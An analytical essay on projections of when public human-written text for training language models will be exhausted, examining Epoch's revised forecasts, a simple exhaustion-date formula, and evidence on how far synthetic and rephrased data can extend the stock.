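Suppose the largest dataset holds D₀ tokens today and grows by g orders of magnitude a year, while the effective stock starts at S₀ tokens and grows by s. After t years the dataset has D₀ × 10^(gt) tokens and the stock has S₀ × 10^(st). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time until exhaustion:

t = log₁₀(S₀/D₀) / (g − s).

If the stock turns out to be k times as large, S₀ becomes kS₀. This adds log₁₀ k to the numerator, so the date moves by

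Δt = log₁₀ k / (g − s).

Doubling the stock delays the projected date by the same amount of time whether the stock goes from 10 to 20 trillion tokens or from 300 to 600 trillion. The length of the delay depends on how fast demand grows, as the table shows for a stock of constant size.

| Yearly growth of datasets | Orders of magnitude a year | 2x stock | 5x stock | 10x stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
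| 1.7-fold (Epoch's 2022 trend) | 0.23 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 2-fold (compute-optimal, with compute growing fourfold) | 0.30 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2.4-fold (Epoch's 2024 trend) | 0.38 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3.7-fold (Epoch AI's trend page) | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the stock grows by 10 percent a year, the top of Epoch's range, then s is 0.04, and a tenfold larger stock delays the projected date by 3.0 years on the 2024 trend instead of 2.6.

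The formula also covers changes in demand, because multiplying demand by some factor has the same effect as dividing the stock by that factor. At fixed compute, fivefold overtraining uses √5 times as much text, so k is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

### The move from 2024 to 2028

Villalobos and colleagues attributed their revision to carefully filtered web text, which raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold, and to repetition, which raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5. They did not say how many years each added. Together they multiply the stock by 10 to 25, which by the formula adds 2.6 to 3.7 years at the 2024 growth rate. Adding those years to the historical projection's median of mid-2024 gives a date between early 2027 and early 2028.

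The published stocks imply a slightly longer delay. The estimate rose from about 11 trillion tokens in 2022 to 300 trillion in 2024, a 27-fold increase that moves the date back 3.8 years. The difference seems to come from the multiplier for web text. Five times the old stock is 50 to 55 trillion tokens, about what remains if developers keep only 10 percent of the indexed web, the strictest filter in the 2024 paper. The central case keeps 20 percent, or 102 trillion distinct tokens, which is nine times the old stock. On those figures, web text accounts for 2.5 years of the delay, and a threefold gain from repeating data accounts for the other 1.3.

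About two thirds of the delay therefore comes from a broader definition of usable text, which not everyone has adopted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and says training datasets are approaching that limit. Starting from that figure instead of 300 trillion would make the projected date 3.9 years earlier. That date would already have passed, since Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

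Epoch's estimate of demand also changed, in the opposite direction. The 2022 projection assumed that datasets double every 15.8 months, or grow by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. *Trends in training dataset sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022) found this rate for language datasets since 1990. The 2024 rate of 0.38 came from models published since 2010, and leaving out the earlier decades may explain much of the increase.

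Combining each stock with each demand trend separates the effects of the two changes. The dates below come from the formula, not from Epoch. They assume that stocks stay constant and that demand starts at 2.5 trillion tokens in September 2021 on the old trend and at 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 on the new one.

| | 2022 demand trend | 2024 demand trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 stock (11 trillion tokens) | Mid-2024 | Early 2024 |
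| 2024 stock (300 trillion tokens) | Late 2030 | Late 2027 |

If Epoch had revised only the stock, the projected date would have moved more than six years later. The new demand trend moves it almost three years earlier. But the same change in demand would have moved the date projected in 2022 by only about five months, because the largest datasets were already close to the old stock and faster growth had less time to compound. So no single number describes how much of the revision was due to demand.

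Nearly all of the change in projected demand came from the growth rate. The starting dataset size changed little, since extending the old trend to the start of 2024 gives about 8 trillion tokens and Epoch used 10 trillion.

The compute-based projection was less sensitive to the new data on datasets. The 2022 version already had datasets doubling every year and gave a median exhaustion date of 2024.1. At that rate, a 27-fold larger stock adds 4.7 years, so changing only the stock moves the date to near the end of 2028, close to the revised date.

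Epoch's 90 percent interval for the effective stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If demand follows its median trend, the formula gives a range of only 2.6 years for the projected date, from mid-2026 to early 2029. The published interval for the date extends to 2032 because demand may also grow more slowly than the trend.

### Years gained or lost under each assumption

The next table starts from the 2024 central case and demand trend. The third column is calculated from the formula, and the last column gives Epoch's own figure where it published one.

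| Changed assumption | Multiple of the stock | Shift from the formula | Shift published by Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps 10% of text | 0.5 | 0.8 years earlier | – |
| Filter keeps 40% of text | 2 | 0.8 years later | – |
| No repetition | 0.33 | 1.3 years earlier | – |
| Repetition worth 5x | 1.7 | 0.6 years later | – |
| Repetition worth 15x | 5 | 1.8 years later | – |
| English is 20% of the web, not 45% | 2.25 | 0.9 years later | – |
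| Non-public text added | 3–5.9 | 1.3–2.0 years later | About 1.5 years later |
| Images and video added | 1.9 | 0.7 years later | – |
| 5x overtraining | 0.45 | 0.9 years earlier | About 1 year earlier (2027) |
| 100x overtraining | 0.1 | 2.6 years earlier | About 3 years earlier (2025) |
| Undertraining after the text runs out | 1 | None | None, but 3–6 more years of slower progress |

A forecaster can add these shifts together because multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. For example, a filter that keeps 40 percent of the text almost exactly offsets fivefold overtraining.

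The row on English concerns a possible bias in the estimated size of Google's index. The word-count method assumes that a sample of the web has the same mix of languages as the index. About 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite a survey that puts the English share of web content at around 20 percent. If the survey is right, the index could be 2.25 times as large as they estimated. They considered this difference too small to change their conclusions, although it moves the date slightly more than doubling the share of text that passes the filter does.

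How much non-public text delays the projected date depends on which estimate of the indexed web is used. Three quadrillion tokens is three times the high estimate but 5.9 times the median, and Epoch's figure of a year and a half falls between the delays implied by those two ratios. The total excludes email. Epoch put unique email text at very roughly 625 trillion tokens, which would add another 0.2 years.

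The row on images and video uses figures from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), a study of several possible limits on training. Epoch AI counts each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, with about 10 trillion of each online, which adds 440 trillion tokens to about 500 trillion of text. Epoch AI says this would allow training runs ten times larger. But compute-optimal training with ten times the compute needs 3.2 times as much data, and adding images and video brings the total to only 1.9 times the text alone. By the formula, this delays the projected date by less than a year.

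The same study uses a higher figure for repetition than the central case. It assumes that five passes over the text cancel out a filter that keeps a fifth of it, which leaves an effective stock of about 500 trillion tokens. This matches the row for a fivefold gain, where the date is 0.6 years later.

All the rows describe one-time changes. An improvement that continues every year changes the denominator of the formula, where a small number can have a larger effect. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 0.8. They did not know how much of this comes from using data more efficiently. Suppose more efficient use of data let developers slow the growth of their datasets by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year without losing performance. Growing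 from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would then take 5.3 years instead of 3.9. A one-time change would have to multiply the stock by 3.4 to cause the same delay.

### Synthetic data as a fixed multiplier

Synthetic data contributed nothing to the revision. In terms of the formula, its multiplier was 1 in both forecasts.

The simplest way to include synthetic data is to assume that rewriting makes each human text worth a fixed number of similar texts. A model might rephrase a web page in several styles or turn it into questions and answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports that, in small models, this kind of rewriting provided 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. If that held for the whole stock of human text, the projected date would be 1.4 to 1.9 years later.

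Much larger multipliers still delay exhaustion by only a few years, because they leave the growth rate of supply unchanged. A factor of 10 adds 2.6 years and a factor of 100 adds 5.3. To delay exhaustion by a decade, rewriting would have to make the human stock equivalent to about 6,300 times as much text. Few other sources of data come near that scale. Astronomy and genomics together might provide 10¹⁸ tokens, over 3,000 times the effective stock of text, but Villalobos and colleagues noted that this data is noisy and extremely repetitive, and they could not tell whether it would help a language model.

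### Synthetic data that grows with compute

The result changes completely if developers can turn compute into useful text without more human writing each time. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take. Suppose a developer with an N-parameter model wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. Under compute-optimal training, the successor has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N, operations.

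Generating a token normally takes 2N operations, but the older model has to write better text than it usually would, or the successor will learn little from it. Based on earlier research, Epoch AI assumed that the older model can reach the quality expected from its successor by working step by step, which takes ten times the usual compute. Generating a token then takes 20N operations, about as many as training on it, so total compute roughly doubles compared with training on human text.

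If compute grows fourfold a year, a doubling takes six months. The developer reaches each level of performance half a year later than it would with unlimited human text, but the delay does not grow. Even a far less efficient process would cause only a limited delay. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program, as to train it. At that ratio, language models would fall about 3.3 years behind and then improve at the old rate.

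The supply of generated text also grows as fast as demand. As compute quadruples each year, compute-optimal models double in size, and each token takes twice as much compute to generate. The same share of compute therefore produces twice as many tokens each year. Compute-optimal datasets also double each year, so g and s are equal, the denominator of the formula is zero, and there is no finite solution for the date. If supply is large enough to begin with, demand never overtakes it.

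The table below compares the two cases, starting when a compute-optimal training run uses all 300 trillion tokens of human text. In both cases, compute grows fourfold a year and the stock of human text stays constant. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Years after human text runs out | Tokens needed | Shortfall with a fixed 5x multiplier | Synthetic tokens needed if supply grows with compute |
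|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 8,100 | 9,300 |

With the fixed multiplier, the developer runs short of text after 2.3 years. If supply grows with compute, there is no shortage, but by the fifth year 97 percent of the training text is synthetic. Avoiding a shortage this way requires synthetic text to work almost as well as human text even when it makes up nearly the whole dataset.

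In an intermediate case, where useful supply grew by 50 percent a year and demand doubled each year, demand would still catch up with supply, but much later. If demand started at 10 trillion tokens and the stock at 300 trillion, this would take 11.8 years, compared with 4.9 if the stock stayed constant.

Producing enough tokens is unlikely to be the difficulty. Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* (2026). That monthly total is over ten times the effective stock of human text. But such counts mainly measure computing effort, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* (2025) pointed out about an earlier total, so little of that text may be worth training on.

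The harder requirement is that the next model learns about as much from each new synthetic batch as it would from fresh human text. Epoch AI called its calculation very speculative and noted that spending more compute on each output usually stops improving quality after a factor of 10 to 100, and the calculation already uses a factor of 10. If later batches mostly repeat earlier ones, the useful supply levels off no matter how many tokens the developer generates. Synthetic data then acts as a fixed multiplier, which postpones the date by only a few years unless the multiplier is in the hundreds or thousands.

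## Why synthetic data stayed out of the headline estimates

In 2024, Epoch's forecasters left synthetic data out of every date they published, even though they expected it to help developers get past the limit on human text. They said they did this because the evidence was weak, and they also had no way to convert synthetic text into an equivalent amount of human text.

### The case made in June 2024

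In the web summary of their revised forecast, Villalobos and colleagues explained why they counted only public human text. Developers train their best models mainly on text, so text was more likely to run short than images or video, which are easier to produce. The forecast excluded synthetic data because researchers did not yet understand it well, and it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

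A shortage of synthetic text was not the reason for leaving it out. In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year from a single company, nearly half of the 102 trillion distinct tokens of usable web text in the central case.

The team was much less certain what a new model would learn from such text, and called the evidence "mixed". In some experiments, models trained repeatedly on other models' output had become more uniform and less realistic. Researchers had reduced the damage somewhat by mixing in human text or making the generated text more varied. Two DeepMind systems had also clearly succeeded with synthetic data. AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry had learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic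 data alone.

Synthetic data's successes came from fields where a developer can easily check the output. Suppose a model writes a hundred programs and an automatic test keeps the ten that work. A new model trained on those ten can learn to write working programs more often, because the test has added information that the first model lacked. There is no such test for an essay. A developer can ask another model to grade it, but the grades are only as good as that model's judgment. Villalobos and colleagues did not know whether synthetic data would be as useful for ordinary language.

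The team still considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage, because developers could produce it on a huge scale and already had some remedies for its problems. But including it in a projection requires knowing how many human tokens one synthetic token can replace, and nobody had measured that for general text. The team described its arguments about alternative sources as "mostly qualitative" and hoped that a better understanding of data quality would eventually make numerical estimates possible.

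Such a rate may be hard to measure even with good experiments. In the discussion under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter suggested that a model learns about as much physics from twenty differently worded explanations of the Schrödinger equation as from reading the first ten twice. Another comment said that very large datasets still help because they contain more examples of rare things, some of which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. If both are right, rewriting a page about a rare subject could help a model a great deal, while rewriting one about a common subject would add almost nothing. The average rate for the whole web would then depend on which pages a developer chose to rewrite and how often.

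### Images and video counted, synthetic text excluded

Two months later, Epoch AI published its study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. This time the forecasters added images and video to the stock and estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens would be available by 2030. Elsewhere they give the range as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which is slightly more consistent with their estimate of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP for the largest possible training run. A stock of 450 trillion tokens is enough for 6.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the formula C = 6D²/20, while 400 trillion is enough for only 4.8 × 10²⁸.

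The study illustrates the upper end of the range with a worked example:

- The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- The internet also holds 40 trillion images and seconds of video. At 100 tokens each, they add 4 quadrillion tokens.
- The combined 6 quadrillion tokens double to 12 quadrillion by 2030.
- A quality filter removes 80 percent, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
- Developers make ten passes over the rest, for a total of 24 quadrillion, which the study rounds to about 20.

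The last step assumes the tenth pass is worth as much as the first. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten passes are worth 7.8 times the distinct data, which gives about 19 quadrillion tokens. Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that for a heavily overtrained model the multiple is about 5.5, which gives about 13 quadrillion.

Epoch AI did convert images and video into text tokens, although the conversion rate was very uncertain. Its central guess was 22 tokens per image or second of video, within a range of 2 to 290. It based this guess on software that can encode an image in as few as 32 tokens, adjusting for the software's smaller vocabulary. This measures how compactly a program can describe a picture, which may have little to do with how much a language model learns from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the training signal in video at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, or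 100 to 1,000 tokens per second if spread over the 10 trillion seconds of video in Epoch AI's estimate.

Synthetic text has no fixed stock, which explains its omission better than the lack of a precise exchange rate does, since forecasters accepted a rough rate for video. The number of videos online is roughly known, so multiplying it by an exchange rate gives a total. But the amount of synthetic text depends on how much compute developers choose to devote to producing it, which forecasters would also have to predict.

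Epoch AI said it was "conservatively" excluding all types of synthetic data because the research was young and the evidence mixed. The word was accurate for that study, since including synthetic data could only have strengthened its conclusion. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electric power was likely to be the first limit. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, and the central estimate for text, images and video together was about 940 trillion, so there was enough data without synthetic text.

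Leaving synthetic data out of an exhaustion forecast makes the predicted date earlier. An omission that is cautious in a study of whether scaling can continue is therefore pessimistic in a forecast of when it will stop.

### The cost of generating training data

Even if synthetic text works, it might cost too much to produce. Epoch AI tested this with a simple case in which a developer uses an existing model to write all the training text for another model, which is trained with ten times as much compute.

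If the generator has N parameters, training the target takes 6√10 × N operations per token. Generating a token takes 20N operations, because Epoch AI assumed that the generator can match the target's quality by reasoning step by step with ten times the usual compute.

The ratio of generation cost to training cost is then

20N / (6√10 × N) = √10/3 ≈ 1.05.

The target model learns to produce directly what the generator could produce only after long reasoning. If the target model then also reasons at length, it can in principle write even better text for its successor.

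Suppose a target model has 15 trillion parameters and needs 300 trillion tokens, enough to use up the stock of human text. Its generator has about 4.7 trillion parameters and produces about 3,000 trillion tokens, including reasoning, to get 300 trillion usable ones. This takes 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and training the target takes another 2.7 × 10²⁸. Generating the data therefore roughly doubles the compute required, which delays the run by about six months if available compute grows fourfold a year.

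The same calculation applies to other gaps between generator and target. If a g-fold increase in reasoning is always equivalent to a g-fold increase in training compute, the ratio becomes √g/3.

| Target's training compute, relative to the generator's | Generation cost, relative to training | Total bill, relative to training on human text | Delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.67 | 1.67 | 4 months |
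| 10x | 1.05 | 2.05 | 6 months |
| 100x | 3.33 | 4.33 | 13 months |

Going up in smaller steps takes less compute. A hundredfold increase made in two tenfold steps takes about half as much compute as one made in a single step, even counting the compute for the intermediate model.

Training on each generated token four times spreads the cost of generating it over four uses and shortens the delay to two months. If a quality check rejects nine out of ten outputs even after the extra reasoning, generation costs more than ten times as much as training, and the delay grows to about 21 months. Cost alone would therefore delay developers by at most a year or two under any of these assumptions, but it is harder to determine whether the text is good enough.

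### The weak steps in the estimate

Much of the argument for synthetic data assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Epoch AI suggested that this holds beyond mathematics and code, since reviewing a research paper or judging a story is usually easier than writing one. It also cited evidence that language models could evaluate text about as well as people do.

An imperfect checker does the most damage on hard problems, which are also the ones a stronger model has most to learn from. Suppose a checker passes 95 percent of correct answers and mistakenly passes 10 percent of wrong ones. If the generator is right one time in five, 30 percent of the answers that pass are wrong, and this rises to 84 percent if the generator is right one time in fifty. Generating more candidates gives the developer more data but does not lower these percentages.

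The tenfold gain from reasoning is another weak assumption. Longer reasoning usually stops helping at 10 to 100 times the usual compute, so the hundredfold case in the table may not be achievable. The gain may also be smaller for ordinary writing than for problems with several logical steps. If ten times the reasoning were equivalent to only three times the training compute, the generator could support a target with only three times its own compute, and generation would take 1.9 times as much compute as training.

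Epoch AI's calculation also covers only one step from generator to target. To keep scaling this way, developers would need a similar gain from every new model, including models that had already learned from their predecessors' reasoning and might benefit less. Reasoning can work out consequences of known physics, but it cannot supply facts the generator has never seen, such as what happened at a town meeting last week.

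When the study appeared, Epoch AI had not yet seen synthetic data work at scale in pre-training a frontier model. Meta had used it for Llama 3.1, but to improve particular abilities, such as handling long documents, using software tools and working in several languages. The precedent for spending heavily on generating data was AlphaGo Zero, which trained on games with exact rules and a clear winner. It shows that a developer may be willing to pay for generated data, but it is weak evidence about data whose quality is hard to judge.

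### What Epoch's forecasters expected

When Epoch announced a dashboard of AI trends on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, a reader asked whether its prediction that text would run out by 2040 took generated text into account. Someone at Epoch replied that it covered only human text. But the "soft consensus" at Epoch was that data would probably not be a big obstacle compared with compute, because generated text and more efficient use of data would make up for the shortage. The person added that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research. At the time, Epoch's published median estimate for when high-quality text would run out was still 2024.

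By June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had offered an argument for this expectation. In the web summary, they observed that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data. They expected this to reverse if data became scarce, with much more money going into synthetic data and other remedies, and wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed". The argument gives good grounds for expecting a large effort, but the confidence that it will work still seems to come mainly from the record of AI research in general. In the paper, they also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 percent. That is half the figure from Epoch's 2022 poll, though the two estimates are not for exactly the same event.

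Synthetic data has a much larger part in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Its executive summary says that finding enough data for the training runs of 2030 may be challenging but "should be surmountable". The report projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. Under compute-optimal training, datasets would have to grow by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Starting from Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, that is nearly 1,300 trillion, more than four times Epoch's 2024 estimate of the effective stock of human text.

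Epoch AI proposed that either of two sources could fill the gap. Images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Ten times the effective stock would be 3,000 trillion tokens. At the report's growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, datasets would grow from 40 trillion tokens to that size by the second half of 2029, close to the report's conclusion that such data would be enough until about 2030. But the report notes that models were weaker with images than with text, and that developers might not find it worthwhile to train on so much video.

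Synthetic data was the other source, and Epoch AI could point to a change in its use. Many observers believed that the newest frontier models relied heavily on it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, had learned by attempting problems with checkable answers. By Epoch AI's account, its training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens, more than ten thousand for each human one. A forecaster can't simply add those trillions to the stock of web text, because in this kind of training the model learns mainly from whether its attempt succeeded, and a long attempt may carry very little information per token.

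The report still does not include an exchange rate. Its only estimate of supply is OpenAI's early-2024 output, which it gives as 100 billion tokens a day rather than 100 billion words. That would add tens of trillions of tokens a year. At 2.7-fold annual growth, a developer with 40 trillion tokens needs another 68 trillion within a year, so OpenAI's output at the 2024 rate would not have been enough. OpenAI's output had probably grown a great deal by 2025, but the report's numbers still support its optimism only loosely.

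Epoch AI also raised two concerns about synthetic data. The first was expense, since developers pay for several attempts at each problem, for simulating the environment in which a model acts, and sometimes for a second model to judge the results. The more basic concern was that a language model can generate only the kind of text it has learned to produce, and important abilities may lie outside that range. Epoch AI responded that tests and simulated environments add information beyond what the model supplies. It concluded that data might never become a bottleneck if the benefits of synthetic data turned out to be general enough.

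### How other forecasters treated synthetic data

The International AI Safety Reports, in which a panel of experts summarizes the evidence for governments, show a similar but more cautious shift. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the panel listed synthetic data among several possible remedies for a data shortage, but warned that it might not improve capabilities as much as real data and might amplify biases. In the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the panel described continued scaling as technically feasible until about 2030. It thought the current pace would probably become infeasible after that, and named data, chips, money and local energy supply as the likely causes.

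By 2026, the panel distinguished more sharply between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers had already trained models on millions of self-generated chains of reasoning whose steps they could verify, but in fields such as creative writing and strategic planning, synthetic data risked compounding errors from one model to the next. Training separate models as verifiers might extend the method to these fields, though the panel called this largely theoretical. The panel did not choose a date when human text would run out. In one of its scenarios for 2030, data supply helps to slow progress, while in another, data supply reaches no substantial limit before then. The panel lists the availability of data after 2030 as an evidence gap.

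In *Slowdown After 2028*, written in May 2025, Nesov expected natural text to run out around 2028 or 2029 but gave no estimate for synthetic text. Synthetic data comes up only in the discussion below the post, where one comment suggests that the filler needed for a trillion-dollar training system, "perhaps synthetic data", could be worse than a sixtieth pass over the best human text. Nesov also discussed reasoning training, which produces its own data, and doubted that it created new abilities. In one study, trained models beat the original model when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original caught up somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training had made existing abilities more reliable. The training runs in that study lasted only 150 to 450 steps, and Nesov expected much larger runs to settle the question by 2028.

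Nesov's post projects that training compute will grow about 3.55-fold a year until funding levels off around 2028 or 2029, and only 1.4-fold a year afterwards. Compute-optimal datasets would then grow by about 18 percent a year instead of doubling, so a one-time fivefold increase in the stock of text would last nearly ten years instead of 2.3. But if generating synthetic text doubled the compute a developer needed, compute growth would take about two years to make up for it instead of six months. If Nesov is right about funding, developers would need much less synthetic text in the 2030s than Epoch's growth rates imply, but would have more reason to limit the compute they use to generate it.

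Some forecasters care less about the total amount of text than about particular kinds, and a count of all usable tokens does not measure how scarce those are. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, another LessWrong post, criticizes a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress for overlooking the supply of suitable long documents, which could run short while the web still had plenty of unused pages. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that difficult problems with easily checked solutions will become especially valuable, because developers can use each one to generate a lot of training data.

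Other writers expect the shortage to slow AI progress. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) describes data as the fossil fuel of AI and "peak data" as one of the main sources of friction, and warns that heavy dependence on synthetic text may reinforce errors. It predicts an end to exponential growth but not to progress.

### Whether the exclusion was justified

The best argument for leaving synthetic data out is that the stock of human text exists regardless of what developers do next. Other researchers can measure it again, dispute the size of Google's index or apply a stricter filter, and see how far the date moves. If the estimates included synthetic data, the median would mostly reflect the forecasters' guess about it, and better measurements of the web would barely change the result. Assuming a fixed fivefold multiplier adds about two years, while assuming a supply that grows with compute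 leaves no date at which data runs out.

Human text is harder to measure than this suggests, though, because machine-written pages are hard to separate out. Estimates of demand also mix the two, since forecasters measure demand by the size of training datasets, which includes any synthetic text that developers have added. A forecast that leaves synthetic text out of supply should leave it out of demand as well. If a quarter of a 40-trillion-token dataset is synthetic, only 30 trillion tokens came from the human stock. Comparing the full 40 trillion with a stock of human text makes the exhaustion date about four months too early, and the error grows as the synthetic share rises.

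The main objection to leaving synthetic data out is that many readers take the exhaustion date as a forecast of stalled progress. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites the 2028 estimate and concludes that the finite supply of human text will become a major bottleneck within a decade. It also describes overtraining as excessive reuse of data that brings exhaustion forward to 2026, but this confuses overtraining with repetition, which delays exhaustion. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, an article about Stanford's AI Index, takes the range of 2026 to 2032 as a sign that AI may be nearing a "structural ceiling". Both discuss synthetic data, but as an unproven remedy for a shortage they treat as established.

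Villalobos and colleagues concluded in the paper that developers would likely overcome the bottleneck, and Epoch's defenders can reply that forecasters aren't responsible for every careless summary. But Villalobos and colleagues also wrote in the introduction that human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", and later called the coming bottleneck an urgent challenge for the long-term progress of AI. A reader who stopped before the discussion of alternatives could reasonably have expected a stall.

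On balance, the forecasters were right to keep synthetic data out of the 2024 median, because any multiplier they chose would have been close to arbitrary. They had less reason to leave it out of their alternative scenarios. For overtraining, they published separate dates of 2025 and 2027, based on assumptions about customer demand that came from theory rather than sales data. They could have done the same for synthetic data, giving a later date for a modest multiplier and no date if supply kept pace with compute. In their 2022 web summary, they also gave a probability that data would slow AI down. In the 2024 summary, they gave no probability and wrote only that they expected the efforts to succeed.

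## How much human text synthetic data can replace

Epoch's forecasters left synthetic data out of their dates partly because nobody knew how many tokens of human text a synthetic token could replace. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure this. In the study closest to the forecasters' question, rephrasing a fixed body of text was worth 1.5 to 1.8 times as much human text as only repeating it. Other papers report gains of five or ten times, but most of those figures describe faster training or better test scores, so forecasters can't apply them to the stock of text.

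How much human text synthetic data can replace also depends on the kind of synthetic text. When a model rephrases a human document, the original limits what the new version can teach, so rephrasing works like a better form of repetition and multiplies the stock of human text by a limited factor. Textbook chapters or stories that a model writes from scratch add to the stock instead, but can teach only what that model has learned. The supply of math and code solutions that pass an automatic check could grow with compute.

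### Model collapse and how to avoid it

When Epoch revised its forecast in June 2024, the best-known experiments on synthetic text were discouraging. Shumailov and colleagues had trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. In the university lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) lists two symptoms of the resulting "model collapse": rare kinds of text disappeared, and the models' outputs became increasingly alike.

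Dohmatob and colleagues described collapse as a change in the scaling law itself. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Dohmatob's group found that even one round of training on synthetic text raised perplexity sharply. In a follow-up experiment on a model with 124 million parameters, collapse occurred even when only 1 percent of the training data was synthetic. Their theory used much simpler models, such as regression, and their language experiments were small.

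Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human data and adding synthetic data to it. Estimating an average shows why. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from T measurements, and the estimate has an error variance of v. The researcher then draws T artificial measurements around that estimate, throws the real ones away and estimates again. Each round adds another v, so after n batches the variance is nv. If the researcher pools all the batches instead, the second batch is half of the pool and moves the estimate by only half of its own error. The third moves it by a third, and so on. The variance becomes

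v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds 1.64v, however many rounds there are.

Developers keep their human text, so collapse is a weak reason to expect harm from synthetic data. But pooling artificial measurements with real ones never brings the variance below v, because the artificial ones add no information. Unlike an average, a language model learns only part of what a text contains on the first reading, so rephrasing the text can help it learn more.

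### Why faster training does not mean more text

Rephrasing at scale began in 2024. Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method that used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite web pages in four styles. According to Tramel, 85 billion rewritten tokens were as useful as about 300 billion original ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset soon followed, and 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens were synthetic.

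Kang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote Common Crawl pages either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Training on the rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary pages. But a mix of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30 percent.

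This evidence doesn't justify multiplying the stock by five or ten. The experiment had plenty of human pages to rewrite, so it did not test whether rewriting makes a limited supply last longer. The ordinary text was also unfiltered. Epoch's effective stock already excludes most such text, and rewriting a messy page as clear English gives some of the same benefit as filtering it out. Applying the speedup to the filtered stock would therefore count part of the gain twice.

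The same problem affects *BeyondWeb* (2025), in which the company DatologyAI describes its own rephrasing method. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the test scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, which made training 7.7 times faster. But DatologyAI rewrote pages from a carefully selected dataset, so some of the advantage comes from the choice of pages. Training was only 2.7 times faster than with synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, which also started from good pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, which is another reason for caution.

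DatologyAI also tested a setting with scarce data. Asking a model to continue existing pages was little better than repeating them, while BeyondWeb, which rewrites web text to fill gaps in it, helped much more. Tramel gives average test scores of 46.2 percent for the continuations and 50.4 percent for BeyondWeb. These scores show that the generation method matters, but not how much extra human text would have had the same effect.

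Better generators don't seem to increase the gain much. *BeyondWeb* reports that an 8-billion-parameter generator was only slightly better than a 3-billion-parameter one. Kang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for 8 billion over 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. The multiplier from rephrasing is therefore unlikely to rise just because developers' models improve, which supports treating it as a fixed factor rather than one that grows with compute.

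### Rephrasing a fixed body of text

To estimate how much rephrasing multiplies the stock of human text, researchers have to hold that text fixed and compare rephrasing with the best use of repetition. Kimi K2's developers made this kind of comparison and, according to Tramel's summary, found that training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing. This favors variety over repetition but doesn't measure how much additional human text the rephrasings could replace.

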